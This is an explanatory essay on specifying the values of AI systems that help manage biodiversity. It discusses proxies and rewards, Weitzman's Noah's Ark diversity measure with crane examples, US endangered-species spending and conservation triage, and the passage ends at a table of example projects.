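# Specifying the values of AI systems that manage biodiversity and ecosystems

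## What an AI steward of ecosystems is and what must be specified

An AI steward is a system that advises on, plans or carries out decisions about species and ecosystems on others' behalf. Park agencies, fisheries ministries and conservation charities routinely decide which species to fund, which land to protect, and whether to step in after a fire or leave the burnt ground alone. A human manager can work from a vague brief because law, colleagues and habit fill in the rest. But a program that searches thousands of possible plans for the one with the highest score ranks them by that score alone, so somebody has to specify beforehand what makes one outcome better than another. This is partly a technical job and largely a moral one. Whoever writes the score has to decide, for example, whether a rare beetle deserves as much money as a rare monkey, and whether a forest may be helped at the expense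 of the people who live in it.

Biodiversity, which most such stewards would look after, is the variety of life at three levels. Genetic diversity is variation within a species, such as the differences between salmon from two rivers. Species diversity is the variety of species in a place. Ecosystem diversity is the variety of ecosystems, such as peat bogs, reefs and savannahs, each a community of organisms together with its soil, water and climate. Diversity can fall at one level while holding steady at another. A hatchery may keep salmon plentiful while the local strains disappear, and a country may keep all its bird species in a few reserves while most of its bogs dry out. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *2030 Targets (with Guidance Notes)* lists separate targets for degraded ecosystems (Target 2) and for extinction and genetic diversity (Target 4). Both belong to the Kunming-Montreal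 Global Biodiversity Framework, which the parties to the UN's biodiversity treaty adopted in December 2022. A steward told to "maximise biodiversity" therefore also needs to be told which level counts, and how much of one level to give up for another.

### Objective, proxy, reward and constraint

Suppose a program opens or closes a marsh's only sluice gate each week, and the owners want the marsh to keep supporting its birds. Their wish becomes an objective once it is precise enough to rank any two outcomes. An objective is the quantity or ordering of outcomes that a decision-maker uses to compare its options, such as "as many breeding species in ten years as today". Nobody can observe that this week, so the owners hang microphones in the reeds and count bird calls. The call count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. If the program learns from the count, the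 count is also its reward, the numerical signal that training teaches a system to increase. The owners may add that the water must never reach the neighbour's hay meadow. This is a constraint, a condition that every option must meet, however well it scores on the objective.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its own actions. The program observes the state of the marsh (water level, season), chooses an action, receives a reward and adjusts its policy, the rule that links states to actions, so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. It repeats this over many rounds, usually in a simulation. If r₁, r₂, … are the weekly rewards, training looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

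r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is usually a little below one, so that a bird call next year counts for less than a call tonight. The constraint removes from the search every policy that floods the meadow. In their survey of conservation AI, Reynolds, Beery and colleagues, in *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, add that such a system may get only intermittent signals of how well it is doing. In ecology this matters a good deal, since a marsh can take years to show damage.

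Suppose that shallow water brings 200 calls a night from twelve species, and deep water brings 500, nearly all from coots. The program learns to keep the water deep, which makes its reward two and a half times higher but drives most of the species away. The software is working correctly, since the owners chose to reward the number of calls. The constraint does not prevent this, because the water can be deep without reaching the meadow. Counting species instead of calls would fix this problem but create another, because a common visitor would count as much as the last pair of bitterns in the county.

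### Advising, planning and acting

The harm a badly chosen reward can do depends on how much of the decision people have handed over to the system. Some systems advise, giving information or a recommendation to a person who decides. Others plan, producing a whole set of choices, such as a map of reserves, that people accept, amend or reject. Others act, changing something in the world without a person approving each step.

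Much of the AI now used in conservation only sorts observations. In the Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area in northern Australia, Indigenous rangers use camera traps to monitor animals of cultural and conservation concern, and researchers ran the images through MegaDetector, a model that finds animals in pictures. According to Xinhua's *AI cuts wildlife monitoring workload for Indigenous rangers in Australia* (2026), the model cut the images needing analysis from 925,088 to 172,290 and the processing time from six months to two. The rangers spent the time saved on land management and species identification. Cornwall (2026), in *Inside the $100M AI bet to track wildlife across the Amazon*, describes a far larger effort of the same kind, Amazon.ia, which aims to track the rainforest's animals in real time. Even sorting has some influence on decisions, because the person who decides may never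 learn of an animal the model missed.

Some recent studies have used AI to inform decisions about ecosystems. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, used a research tool built on a large language model for *From global ambition to national commitments* (2026), its study of what countries have promised for nature. An appendix lists the prompts for one of the targets. Such a study informs governments but does not bind them. At a local scale, *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) describes an AI analysis of the wetlands of Kolkata, which combined physical and social data and found that 60% of what the wetlands provide to people is under threat. Planners can use the result to decide where to build and where to conserve.

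*RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026) studies planning by dividing the basin into a grid. The state is the share of each cell under forest, wetland, rangeland and other uses, and each action shifts some land from one use to another. The target is ecosystem service value, an estimate of what the land's services, such as clean water, are worth to people. The template comes from work on cities, where the target was lower carbon emissions, and it will optimize whatever number its designers supply. Like the bird calls, ecosystem service value is a proxy, and a species of no known use adds little to it. *Beyond Expected Value* (November 2026) applies a newer form of reinforcement learning to conservation planning, the field in which CAPTAIN, an earlier system that learns which areas to protect, became known.

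Reynolds and colleagues report that AI-powered cameras in various countries warn communities when elephants or tigers are nearby. These cameras are the nearest thing to a system that acts. Their warnings change what people do, though people still choose how to respond. None of these systems has full authority over an ecosystem.

The steps from one degree to the next can still be small. A plan for a sluice gate becomes an action once somebody connects the program to the motor. A manager who signs every plan unread has in effect handed over the decision. The University of Cambridge's *To save nature, AI needs our help* compares this danger to following a satnav when you know it is taking you the wrong way.

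### What conservationists hope for and fear

The 2025 survey by Reynolds and colleagues is a horizon scan, a structured method by which experts identify developments likely to matter. Its panel of 27 (18 conservation scientists and nine computer scientists and AI specialists) proposed 104 uses of AI. Each member privately scored the ideas on a combination of likely impact and likelihood of being realized. The panel then discussed the top 28 at a workshop, for ten minutes each, and scored them again to reach a final list of 21. Most of these help people gather information or make predictions, for example by telling individual animals apart by their looks or voices, hearing whales through seabed telecom cables, finding evidence in languages other than English, or simulating an ecosystem in a "digital twin". Only a few come close to making decisions, including systems that rank places for restoration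 and language models that advise conservationists. The panel was asked for promising ideas, and it concedes that a different group might have produced a different list.

The same experts worry about the loss of field skills, models that present invented facts as true, cameras that end up tracking people and damage relations with local communities, and "AI colonialism". Reynolds says in the University of Cambridge article that many of the most important ecosystems lie in poorer countries, where people have the least access to AI infrastructure. He considers it unfair to take data from studies there, train models on it and then dictate how people there manage their land. More accurate predictions would not resolve this complaint, because it is about who sets the objective.

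In *Beyond the Hype*, a review in the journal *Conservation Letters*, Sandbrook argues that conservation has been too optimistic about technology and has paid too little attention to risk. The dangers he lists include misuse by bad actors, AI's demand for energy, land and water, biased training data, and enthusiasm for AI that draws effort away from other work. He asks the sector to weigh unintended consequences, adopt a principle of transparency, and protect its staff, skills and independence. He also recommends that conservation invest in research and advocacy on how AI will change farming, health and labour markets, because these are major drivers of biodiversity loss. If he is right, the AI systems that affect wildlife most may not be the ones described as stewards.

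More recent statements range from confident to wary. The Nature Conservancy's *Responsible AI Use and Related Infrastructure Development* (April 2026) treats AI as a tool for climate and biodiversity work under human oversight and scientific judgment. In The Conversation's *AI in nature conservation* (2026), Cloete, Spear and three other South African researchers warn that a sound model trained in a city might "hear" pigeons everywhere, and that a chatbot might recommend planting trees on savannah, where grassland is the natural state. They want checks that catch fabricated information, limits that stop chatbots from overriding human knowledge, and compulsory disclosure of the prompts used to produce advice. The University of Oxford's *Scientists set out roadmap for the next generation of AI* reports that in November an international group described its hopes for models that learn from many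 kinds of ecological data and predict how ecosystems respond to change. Such predictions would make a steward more capable but would not determine which of the predicted futures to prefer.

### Target 3: 30% of land and sea by 2030

Governments have agreed on something that looks like an objective for land and sea. Target 3 of the Kunming-Montreal framework calls for effective conservation and management, by 2030, of at least 30% of land and inland waters and at least 30% of seas and coasts. The Convention on Biological Diversity's official text gives special emphasis to areas of particular importance for biodiversity and ecosystem functions. The conserved areas must form a well-connected, equitably governed network that represents the range of ecosystems. The network may consist of protected areas or of "other effective area-based conservation measures", which are places that conserve nature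 without being parks. Any use of these areas must be sustainable and consistent with conservation. Countries must also recognise Indigenous and traditional territories, where these exist, and respect the rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities.

As in the marsh example, the 30% is a proxy, and the clauses on governance and rights work best as constraints. A program that only had to meet the percentage could do so by protecting ice and desert, or land whose residents lack the power to object. The second possibility is more troubling because conservation has a long record of displacing local people. The Forest Peoples Programme, which supports Indigenous communities, warns that rushing to create more protected areas under older conservation models could increase the harm.

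Countries reviewed their progress at COP17, the seventeenth conference of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which closed in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October 2026. They noted "with deep concern" that the 2030 targets "will not be achieved" unless action speeds up rapidly, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The deadline is still 2030. The Convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) describes the response, a set of shared priorities called the Yerevan Pathway. It also describes the Sevan Guidelines, the working rules of a new permanent body meant to strengthen the role of Indigenous peoples and local communities in biodiversity policy. Carbon Brief reports that developed countries missed their commitment of at least $20 billion a year by 2025, so any steward, human or artificial, will face more good projects than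 it can fund.

Measured by area, the world is a little over halfway to the goal of protecting 30% of the planet by 2030 on land, and a third of the way at sea. HAC for Nature and People, an alliance of governments that promotes the goal, puts coverage at 17.16% of land and inland waters. Ocean coverage passed 10% in April, according to IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026), but areas whose managers had assessed and reported their effectiveness covered only 1.3% of the ocean in the last full analysis, from 2024. Under present pledges, a 2026 draft of the Convention on Biological Diversity's global report projects coverage of about 23% of land and inland waters by 2030, while Together for the Ocean's *New analysis finds protecting 30% of the planet by 2030* (2026) projects about 27% for land and 12% for the ocean. The draft puts present marine coverage at more than 20%, about twice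 IUCN's figure, because it measures protected waters as a share of countries' own maritime zones rather than of the whole ocean.

Fewer countries have set targets for the conditions than for the percentage. In the same draft, 78% of countries have national targets that address the 30% on land at least to some extent, compared with 37% for equitable governance and 33% for the rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities. None of the indicators that countries submitted for Target 3 covers those rights. Dwyer (2026), summarising the final report in *COP17*, gives the target an overall score of 0.38 out of 1 and still lists the recognition of Indigenous and local territories among the poorly monitored parts. An AI steward that learned from countries' reports would learn a lot about how much area is conserved but very little about whose territory it is. The next official evaluation of the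 target is due in 2027.

To avoid this, the steward's builders have to specify what counts as diversity, how to ration money among species, which proxy to reward, and how to treat irreversible losses. They have to specify which beings and things have value, which rights limit the options the steward can consider, how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, and when the steward should leave the decision to someone else. If the steward is a language model, they also need to find out how it actually decides in hard cases that test these instructions.

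## Measuring diversity: Weitzman's Noah's Ark problem

An AI steward with a limited budget will save some species and lose others, so its owners have to specify which losses matter more. Counting species is a poor guide because it gives the last survivor of an ancient lineage the same weight as one of a dozen near-identical relatives. In the 1990s, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman developed a better measure of diversity and a rule for spending money based on it. The rule is a one-line formula, and someone has to estimate or decide nearly every term in it.

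### Diversity as a sum of differences

*On Diversity* (Weitzman 1991) measures the diversity of a group of species from the distances between pairs. Weitzman reasoned that there is little hope of saying how diverse a group is without being able to say how different two species are. *What to Preserve?* (1993) applies the measure to the world's fifteen species of crane. The distances came from experiments by Carey Krajewski, who joined single strands of DNA from two species into a hybrid and heated it until half of it had separated. Poorly matched strands separate at a lower temperature than well-matched ones, and the distance is the size of that drop in hundredths of a degree Celsius. On this scale, the Eurasian and hooded cranes are 7 apart, and the grey crowned and sandhill cranes are 392 apart.

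Write d(i, Q) for the distance from species i to its closest relative in a group Q. This is the species' distinctiveness, how much it differs from its nearest surviving relative. The diversity V of a group S is then

V(S) = the largest value, over every species i in S, of V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)

To apply the rule, we remove one species from the group and add its distance from its nearest remaining relative to the diversity of the remaining species. We repeat this for each species in the group, and the largest total is the group's diversity. We calculate the diversity of each smaller group the same way until only one species is left, which has a fixed starting value. For cranes, Weitzman used 680, the distance to their nearest relative outside the family, a wading bird called the limpkin.

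Among three crane species, for example, the black crowned and grey crowned cranes are 86 apart, and the sandhill crane is 384 from the black crowned and 392 from the grey crowned. Removing the black crowned crane gives 86 plus the diversity of the other two (392 + 680, where 680 is the diversity of a single species), which makes 1,158. Removing either of the others gives 1,150. The diversity of the three is the larger total, 1,158. If the black crowned crane dies out, diversity falls by 86. If both crowned cranes die out, it falls by 478, more than five times as much, because a whole lineage is lost.

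Weitzman also showed that V is the total branch length of an evolutionary tree that the same rule generates. Losing a species reduces V by roughly the length of its own branch. He kept other reasons for conservation out of this number. He remarked that people who want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity often mean that the bird is beautiful or majestic, which is a good reason to save it but not one about diversity.

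### Loading the Ark

*The Noah's Ark Problem* (Weitzman 1998) added risk and money. Marginal Revolution's obituary, *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019), quotes the central passages. In the paper's model, a flood is coming and the Ark has room for only some species. Each species is a library and its genes are the books. Closely related species share many books, so when a library burns, the world loses only the books that no surviving library has. The Ark's capacity, B, stands for the conservation budget, and boarding stands for a project such as protecting a habitat.

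Boarding improves a species' chances without guaranteeing its survival. Species i has some probability of surviving without help. A full project costs Cᵢ and raises that probability by ΔPᵢ, and a fraction of the project costs the same fraction of the money. Noah chooses the survival probabilities P₁, P₂, … that maximise

W + U₁P₁ + U₂P₂ + …

without spending more than B. Here W is expected diversity, the number of different books Noah can expect to survive. Uᵢ is the direct utility of species i, which covers whatever people value in it apart from diversity. Pandas are cute and goats are useful, as Marginal Revolution puts it.

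With two libraries of M₁ and M₂ books, J of which are in both, and with independent risks,

W = M₁P₁ + M₂P₂ − J × P₁P₂

The last term removes the double count when both libraries survive. Suppose each library has 100 books, 40 of them shared, and the survival probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Noah can raise either probability by 0.01 at the same cost. Helping the safe library adds 0.01 × (100 − 40 × 0.01), or 0.996 expected books. Helping the endangered one adds 0.01 × (100 − 40 × 0.99), or 0.604. Noah should help the safe library, because the shared books are already almost certain to survive there and saving the endangered library would add little beyond its 60 unique books. Weitzman used the same probabilities to make this point, which most conservationists would find perverse.

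He also proved that the best plan is always "extreme", meaning that Noah fully protects some species and gives others no protection, with at most one in between. Suppose each library has a survival probability of 0.2 without help and 0.8 with full protection, and the budget covers full protection for one library. Splitting the money gives each library a probability of 0.5, and Noah can expect 50 + 50 − 40 × 0.25 = 90 different books. Spending it all on one library gives 80 + 20 − 40 × 0.16 = 93.6. The second plan does better because the two libraries are less likely to survive together, so less of the money goes on duplicates. With more species, Noah can take any two that are partly protected and shift money from one to the other. Shifting it in at least one of the two directions never makes the result worse, so he can repeat this until at most one species is partly protected.

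This still leaves open which species should board. An exact answer is hard to compute because the worth of each library depends on which others survive. Komusiewicz and Schestag (2026) note that maximising the surviving branch length is NP-hard once species differ in cost, so no known method is fast in every large case. Weitzman wanted a simpler rule anyway, because Noah "is a practical outdoors man" who needs a list he can use at the ark's door.

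He got the list by linearising the objective, that is, by replacing a curve with a straight line that touches it at one point. The point he chose was the situation before any species has received help. There, a small rise in Pᵢ adds diversity at a rate Dᵢ and utility at a rate Uᵢ. If Noah treats both rates as fixed, a full project for species i is worth (Dᵢ + Uᵢ) × ΔPᵢ, and its value per dollar is

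Rᵢ = (Dᵢ + Uᵢ) × ΔPᵢ / Cᵢ

- Rᵢ is the priority of species i. Noah boards the highest R, then the next, until the money runs out.
- Dᵢ is its distinctiveness, averaged over the chances that its various relatives survive.
- Uᵢ is its direct utility, in the same units as Dᵢ.
- ΔPᵢ is how much the project raises its probability of survival.
- Cᵢ is the cost of the project.

A $2 million project that raises the probability of survival from 0.5 to 0.7, for a species with D = 100 and U = 20, scores 120 × 0.2 / 2 = 12 per million dollars. Because the list is an approximation, following it may not produce the best plan. *Conservation priorities when species interact* (Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier, 2014) proved that following such a list is still better than protecting nothing, and put an upper limit on the error, which grows with the curvature of the objective.

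### Fifteen cranes

In his crane study, Weitzman asked specialists how likely each species was to die out in the wild within 50 years, and called their answers "best guesses". The whooping crane and the Siberian crane tied for the highest risk, at 0.35, for different reasons. The wild flock of whooping cranes had only about 150 birds, but that was up from 16 in 1941, and they migrated between well-protected sites in Canada and the United States. There were about 2,500 Siberian cranes, but their number was falling, and they migrated more than 5,000 miles through countries that could offer much less protection.

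The whooping crane has a close relative, the Eurasian crane, at a distance of 29, which is almost certain to survive. The Siberian crane's nearest relative, the sarus crane, is 107 away. If both relatives survive, losing the Siberian crane would reduce diversity about 3.7 times as much as losing the whooping crane, although a ranking by risk alone would treat the two equally. With U set to zero, a project for the whooping crane would have to raise its survival probability 3.7 times as much per dollar to rank equally with one for the Siberian crane. Weitzman's full calculation gave a ratio of about 2.3. It covered all 32,768 combinations of surviving and extinct cranes, in steps of 50 years, and discounted future diversity at 2.5% a year.

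Africa's two crowned cranes give a stranger result. They are 86 apart and very distant from all other cranes. The specialists gave the black crowned crane a 0.19 chance of extinction and the grey only 0.06. Suppose the other thirteen species survive. With probability 0.81 the black crowned crane survives too, and then the grey adds 86 to diversity. With probability 0.19 the black dies out, and then the grey is the last of its lineage and adds 348, its distance to the nearest other crane. The same reasoning applies to the black, whose nearest relative outside the pair is 336 away. Extra survival is therefore worth

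- grey crowned: 0.81 × 86 + 0.19 × 348 ≈ 136
- black crowned: 0.94 × 86 + 0.06 × 336 ≈ 101

for each unit of probability. A little extra safety does more good for the bird that is already safer. Weitzman checked this by taking 0.01 of survival from the black and giving it to the grey. The chance that both survive falls from 0.7614 to 0.76, and the chance that both die out falls from 0.0114 to 0.01. The two changes are the same size, but losing both birds would end the lineage, so the trade is worth making. He called this the crowned-crane paradox. Krajewski had measured few of the black crowned crane's distances, and Weitzman filled in the rest largely from the grey's, though he reported that other ways of doing so made no substantial difference.

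A list drawn up in advance can also become inaccurate once one of the pair is protected. If Noah makes the grey crowned crane completely safe, extra survival for the black crowned crane is worth only 86, but it is still listed at 101.

The table lists six of the fifteen crane species. Marginal diversity is the value of a small improvement in a species' chance of survival, using the same improvement for every species. Conservation potential is the value of cutting a species' risk of extinction by a percentage that is the same for every species. Weitzman scaled each column to add up to 100 over all fifteen species.

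| Crane | Extinction probability | Distance to nearest relative | Marginal diversity | Conservation potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey crowned | 0.06 | 86 | 14.1 | 5.8 |
| Sandhill | 0.01 | 114 | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Siberian | 0.35 | 107 | 10.3 | 24.6 |
| Black crowned | 0.19 | 86 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Whooping | 0.35 | 29 | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Red-crowned | 0.29 | 24 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

Which column to use depends on costs. If raising the probability of survival by 0.01 costs the same for every species, marginal diversity is the right measure, and the grey crowned crane comes first, followed by the sandhill, the safest crane of all. Weitzman thought it more plausible that a high risk is cheaper to reduce than a low one. If cutting a species' extinction risk by a tenth costs the same whatever its initial risk, conservation potential is the right measure. The crowned-crane paradox then disappears, and the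 Siberian crane ranks first by a wide margin, followed by the white-naped, wattled, black crowned and whooping cranes.

Weitzman concluded that the Siberian crane deserved extraordinary effort. Rich countries had spent heavily on the whooping and red-crowned cranes, but these belonged to a cluster of close relatives that he did not consider the main problem. He also criticised American policy under the Endangered Species Act for waiting until a species is close to extinction and then paying almost any price to rescue it. "It may already be too late when a species is considered endangered," he wrote, adding that preventing the decline might be much cheaper.

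The criticism is weaker than it seems because it relies on the crowned crane example, which works only under the cost assumption Weitzman found less plausible. He had no firm figures for the cost of making any crane safer, and he described his case as "the germ of an argument". The recommendation he could defend without such figures was to find out the costs and compare projects by the diversity gained per dollar. A steward would need the same figures for its ranking to mean much.

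### Species that eat or help one another

Weitzman's formula treats each species' chance of survival as independent of the others'. Courtois and colleagues observe that this suits a zoo or a gene bank better than a living ecosystem, where a species that is saved can feed, pollinate or kill another. Weitzman himself suggested in the crane paper that a fuller model could link the risks of predators and prey. Courtois and colleagues worked out how to rank any number of linked species.

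Suppose one is a predator and the other its prey. Projects for the two cost the same and have the same direct effect on survival. The benefit D + U is 1.1 for the predator and 1.0 for the prey, so Weitzman's formula puts the predator first. Now let each unit of prey survival add 0.3 to the predator's, and each unit of predator survival take 0.1 from the prey's. The effects feed back on each other, since more prey means more predators, which in turn eat some of the extra prey. Solving the two equations together means dividing by 1 − 0.3 × (−0.1) = 1.03:

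- effort on the predator: (1.1 − 0.1 × 1.0) / 1.03 ≈ 0.97
- effort on the prey: (1.0 + 0.3 × 1.1) / 1.03 ≈ 1.29

With these interactions, the order reverses because money spent on the prey helps both animals, while money spent on the predator partly offsets its own benefit. The predator would need a benefit of more than 1.57 to rank above the prey.

By the same principle, a project's score for a longer list is the sum of its effects on every species, each weighted by that species' D + U, multiplied by ΔP / C. A dull insect can rank above a handsome bird if enough birds depend on the insect. The ranking of two plants competing for the same ground can also reverse if one harms its rival less than the rival harms it.

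But the correction needs numbers that ecologists rarely have. A thousand species have 999,000 possible one-way effects on each other, and the model treats each as a fixed number, though in a real ecosystem it may change as populations rise and fall. Courtois and colleagues suggest that experts could supply estimates, but they acknowledge that standard models of where species live and how likely they are to persist do not directly account for interactions. Since leaving an interaction out amounts to assuming that it is zero, a steward could at least include the few that everybody knows to be strong, such as the one between a plant and its only pollinator.

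### What the United States paid for

US government decisions under the Endangered Species Act do not appear to follow Weitzman's rule, so the steward's builders cannot implement it by copying existing practice. *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (Metrick and Weitzman 1996) used proxies for the terms of the formula to test which of them predicted the government's decisions to list a species for protection and to spend money on it, in a sample of 511 vertebrates. A species counted as distinctive if it was the only member of its genus, the group just above species. A rating by The Nature Conservancy measured the threat, and body length and class (mammal, bird, fish and so on) were proxies for human affection. The "visceral" characteristics, size and class, mattered much more than the scientific ones. Metrick and Weitzman's earlier paper on the same question, *Patterns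 of behavior in biodiversity preservation*, reported that animals at lower risk of extinction received more money than those at higher risk.

Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999) gives examples of conservation spending. The grizzly bear, which has healthy populations in Alaska and Canada, received $12.6 million from 1989 to 1991. The northern spotted owl, a subspecies whose nearly identical relatives are in little danger, received $26.4 million over three years. The sand skink, a small Florida lizard that is the only member of its genus and was in real danger of extinction, received less than $10,000.

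Borck repeated the analysis in *Decision-Making in Endangered Species Management*, with data up to 1997 and a sample over a quarter larger. Among animals of the same length and level of threat, the chance of being on the protected list was 72% for a bird, 59% for a mammal, 38% for a fish and 17% for an amphibian. By law, listing was supposed to depend only on scientific grounds. Species in greater danger again received less money. One explanation, which Borck takes from Metrick and Weitzman, is that people look after charismatic animals earlier, so the charismatic species on the list are less endangered and also attract more money.

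This is less of a failure than it appears, because spending more on a safer species can be the right choice under Weitzman's own model, as the crowned cranes showed. Borck's data don't include the cost of each recovery, so we can't use them to work out how much diversity the same money would have saved elsewhere. The owl and the skink are stronger evidence of failure. The owl has a low D because it is a subspecies with nearly identical relatives that are safe, while the skink has a high D because it is the only species in its genus. To justify the difference in spending, somebody would have to put a high U on the owl or show that the skink was beyond help.

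Later data partly change this picture. In *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, Moore, Stokes and colleagues analysed spending from 1993 to 2016 and listing decisions for a far wider range of species, including plants and invertebrates. They found no clear preference among vertebrate classes, but a large bias towards vertebrates over all other species. A one-step rise on the government's three-point threat scale was associated with about 15% more spending, so by that measure more endangered species were no longer at a disadvantage. Chinook salmon and steelhead trout received 32% of all spending, about $8.1 billion. These fish have commercial and recreational value, which would count towards U.

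Moore and colleagues also had a better measure of distinctiveness, based on evolutionary trees. It had no detectable effect on which species the government listed, though that test had scores for only about 1,500 species. The older studies had relied on measures like the size of a species' genus, which explained only 3.6% of the variation in the tree-based measure. Their finding that uniqueness hardly matters may therefore be partly due to poor measurement.

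Metrick and Weitzman (1998), in *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation*, traced the trouble to the "fuzziness of the objective function". Nobody had settled what the money was meant to achieve. According to Harvard Magazine, they wanted the country either to correct its spending or to admit that it preferred large, attractive animals. An AI steward that learned its objective from the historical record would adopt this preference without anyone having to defend it.

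### Filling in the formula

Weitzman's formula requires a value for U but provides no way to find one. In the crane study he left direct benefits out and said that they "can always be added on later". Adding them is harder than this suggests, because D is measured in books or hundredths of a degree and U has to be in the same units. The whooping crane has a distinctiveness of about 29 and the Siberian crane 107, so the two tie if people's affection for the whooping crane is worth 78 units more than their affection for the Siberian. The theory provides no way to judge whether 78 units is a lot. Surveys that ask people what they would pay to save a species could put U into dollars, but then D needs a price as well. Moore and colleagues found usable estimates for only 36 listed American species. For most of them, the public's total willingness to pay exceeded government spending. Surveys also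 can't settle the moral question of whose utility should count and whether animals have any of their own.

In 2002, the economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proposed an alternative to D in which people list the attributes they care about, give each a weight, and measure a group's diversity by adding up the weights of all attributes that at least one member has. They proved that the distances between pairs of members are enough to calculate this total only when the attributes fit a suitably simple pattern, such as a family tree.

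Pairwise distances don't always determine how many different things a collection contains. For example, three libraries might hold two books each, with every pair of libraries sharing exactly one book. If all three own the same classic plus one book of their own, they hold four titles in total. If the first holds books A and B, the second B and C, and the third C and A, they hold three. The pairwise distances are identical, so Weitzman's rule gives four in both cases. Genes inherited down a tree mostly follow the first pattern. Traits such as diet, migration and digging can follow the second, so a steward told to preserve the variety of what animals do could overcount that variety if it relied on pairwise distances.

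Conservation biologists more often use phylogenetic diversity, the total branch length of an evolutionary tree in millions of years. For a whole group this is very close to Weitzman's V. Differences appear when someone has to score a single species. The EDGE programme of the Zoological Society of London (the letters stand for "evolutionarily distinct and globally endangered") divides each branch equally among the living species that descend from it. A species' share of all its ancestral branches is its evolutionary distinctiveness, ED. The programme's original score was

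EDGE = ln(1 + ED) + GE × ln 2

where GE runs from 0 for a species of least concern to 4 for a critically endangered one. Each step up in danger has the same effect as doubling 1 + ED. On the 1993 figures, the two crowned cranes would have nearly equal ED, since they split the same long branch, and the black crowned crane would rank higher if its greater risk put it in a higher category. Weitzman's marginal diversity puts the grey first. EDGE identifies species that are both unusual and in trouble, while marginal diversity measures what a small improvement in survival would achieve. A steward's builders could easily install one of these numbers in the belief that it was the other.

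The rule that Noah should concentrate his money depends on costs rising linearly with survival probability. In the example of the two libraries, full protection for one gave 93.6 expected books and an even split gave 90. Suppose instead that raising a library's survival probability from 0.2 to 0.5 costs $1 million and raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 costs another $2 million. With $2 million, Noah can bring both libraries to 0.5 and expect 90 books, or bring one to 0.65 and expect 79.8, so spreading the money is better. Courtois and colleagues cite evidence that costs follow this pattern for threatened Australian birds, with each further gain in safety costing more as the risk approaches zero. Weitzman defended the assumption of linear costs as acceptable when the probabilities change only a little, but a program that considers full rescues has to deal with larger changes.

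Under an extreme plan, an error in one estimate can also misdirect all the money. The grey crowned crane outranks the black crowned crane because specialists put the grey's risk at 0.06. If its true risk were 0.21, extra survival for the black would be worth slightly more, and a steward with money for only one of them should switch the entire sum. Weitzman found that specialists broadly agreed on the order of risk among cranes but disagreed more about the actual probabilities. There is much less evidence for most beetles and fungi. A program that ranks thousands of projects will also tend to select those whose benefits have been overestimated, because an overestimate raises a project's rank.

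It would help to run the ranking many times with different plausible estimates and see which species stay near the top. Perry and Shankar, in *The state-contingent approach to the Noah's Ark problem*, go further and plan for several possible futures at once, so that Noah prepares for bad conditions before they arrive. They find that this changes which species board the Ark. I don't think either method fixes bad data, but both would show a steward's owners when a list that looks certain rests on one expert's guess.

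### Are species like books?

Sayre, a scholar of English, objects to the library metaphor itself. His 2017 article, *The Alexandrian Library of Life*, follows the comparison between extinction and the burning of the ancient library of Alexandria through decades of scientific and popular writing. Nobody can preserve a living species by copying it, as people do with texts. To show where the metaphor leads, Sayre cites Gregory Benford, an astrophysicist and novelist who proposed in 1992 that scientists freeze samples of as many threatened species as possible and leave later generations to revive them. Sayre fears that policymakers will give up on a habitat once they believe its inhabitants' genomes are safe in an archive. He also thinks the urge to collect everything echoes the empires that gathered the scrolls at Alexandria.

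Part of this does not apply to Weitzman's mathematics, which uses books only to track what related species share. The crane study defined extinction as extinction in the wild. Weitzman noted that cranes breed in captivity, with varying success, but did not count captive birds as survivors, so frozen crane DNA would add nothing to V either.

But the outcome depends on how P is defined. The 1998 model describes the survival of libraries, and W counts distinct genes. If a steward's builders programmed it to maximise the number of genes that still exist somewhere, cold storage would probably be the cheapest way to score well, and the program could let the marshes disappear. Its plan would then be the one Sayre warned about. The builders can avoid this by defining P as the probability that a species has a self-sustaining population in the wild, and by checking that the data measure the same thing.

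Sayre also points out that the library at Alexandria held manuscripts, not printed books, and suggests that species may be more like manuscripts. Handwritten copies of the same text differ slightly, as do populations of the same salmon species. A model with one library per species misses this variation. Weitzman said his method could include differences within a species if somebody measured them, which would mean treating each population as its own library. The list of candidates for the Ark would then be far longer, with many more survival probabilities to guess.

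## Conservation triage and the species left without money

Weitzman's formula ranks species, but an agency must also decide how far down the list to fund. Conservation triage means ranking conservation projects by expected benefit per unit of cost and leaving the lowest ones unfunded. The term comes from medicine, where staff sort patients when they cannot treat everyone at once. Some conservationists regard triage as ordinary good management, while others think it encourages governments to accept extinction. The dispute matters for an AI steward because any program designed to get the most benefit from a fixed budget will practise triage, even if its owners don't call it that.

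### From a ranking to a budget

In 2009, Liana Joseph, Richard Maloney and Hugh Possingham published the project prioritisation protocol, a method for dividing a budget among New Zealand's threatened species. Each project receives a score:

score = W × B × S / C

- W is the weight of the species, meaning how much its survival matters compared with that of other species. If every W is 1, all species count equally.
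- B is the benefit, the amount by which the project would raise the species' chance of survival if it worked.
- S is the chance that the project will work.
- C is its cost.

This rule is close to Weitzman's, but it uses W in place of distinctiveness plus utility and adds a separate term for the risk of failure. The agency works down the resulting list, as Noah does in Weitzman's model.

Suppose an agency has a budget of 10 and three possible projects, for an orchid, a frog and a parrot, each with a weight of 1. The expected benefit is B × S, the number of extra species the agency can expect to survive.

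| Project | Expected benefit | Cost | Benefit per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchid | 0.4 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Frog | 0.6 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Parrot | 0.9 | 9 | 0.10 |

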